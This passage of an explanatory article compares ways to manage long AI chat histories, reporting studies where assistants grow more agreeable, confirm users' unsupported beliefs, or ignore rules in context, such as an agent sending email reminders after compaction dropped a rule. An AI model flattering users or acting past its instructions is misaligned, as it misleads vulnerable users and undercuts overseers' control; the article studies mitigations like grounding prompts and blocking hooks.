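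These summaries, like the profiles in the study by Jain and colleagues, carry a small part of the history into a new chat, but the two can have opposite effects on a model. A profile describes the user, and several models became more agreeable when they received one. A safety summary explains why caution may be necessary.

### Grounding during a conversation

Developers can also leave the history in place and add text that counteracts it, most simply by reminding the model of an instruction. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared two interventions of this kind against no intervention. One added grounding prompts at intervals during the conversation, and the other gave the assistant a safety-oriented role once.

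Nine simulated users each had one 12-turn conversation under each of the three conditions, 27 in total. Two judge models scored how strongly the assistant confirmed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. With periodic grounding, the average score was 0.55 points lower than with no intervention (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It was only 0.03 points lower than with the single framing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

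The reduction compared with no intervention is probably real for these nine users (p = 0.0078), but it is weak evidence about other users. Nine conversations per condition are also far too few to detect rare failures. If an assistant seriously endorsed a delusion in 1 per cent of conversations, there would be a 91 per cent chance of seeing no such case in nine conversations.

The study also cannot show that repeating the grounding is unnecessary. The interval for the difference between the two interventions runs from −0.20 to 0.18, so repetition could add more than a third of the main effect. Twelve turns may be too few for a single framing to lose its influence. The judges did not see the intervention prompts, but they may have had some indication of the condition from the assistant's replies. A simple program could guess the condition from those replies in 56 per cent of cases, against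 33 per cent by chance.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it removes | What it keeps | How it can fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The whole conversation | Standing instructions and any stored memory | Useful facts and warnings disappear | Follows from statelessness |
| Clearing tool results | Old output from tools | Messages from the user and the assistant | A later step needs a cleared result | Scores close to those with summaries alone (Salle and colleagues) |
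| Sliding window | The oldest turns | The most recent turns | Early instructions disappear | More accurate running sums (Sinha and colleagues) |
| Compaction | The wording of older turns | What the summariser considered important | Rules disappear without a trace | 17% of added rules kept (Wang and colleagues); 81% of constraints in real sessions (Salle and colleagues) |
| Compaction with a separate list of rules | The wording of older turns | The summary and the rules | Withdrawn rules may remain | 90–95% of rules kept (Wang and colleagues) |
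| Stored profile | Most details of earlier chats | Facts about the user | The model agrees too readily | Up to 45 points more agreement (Jain and colleagues) |
| Safety summary | Everything unrelated to serious risk | Earlier warning signs | A false note causes needless caution | Gains of 16–52%, without baselines (OpenAI) |
| Periodic grounding | Nothing | The whole conversation | The old replies still influence the model | 0.55 points less endorsement in a 27-conversation pilot (Liu and colleagues) |

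The studies of compaction measured rule-following and task scores, not whether a summary also returns a model to its usual tone and opinions. It might, because it removes the assistant's old replies, whose pattern the model would otherwise continue. But a summary can also state a mistaken conclusion as an established fact and omit the discussion that might have exposed the mistake.

With every method in the table, the model may ignore a rule even when the rule is in its context. Anthropic therefore advises Claude Code users not to rely on instruction files to prevent an action. Users can instead set up a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool and can block it whatever the context contains. In the invoice example, a hook that blocked outgoing email until the user approved it would have stopped the reminders even after the summary left out the rule. Hooks work for actions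 that software can recognise, such as sending an email or deleting a file, but they cannot easily detect that an assistant has become too agreeable.
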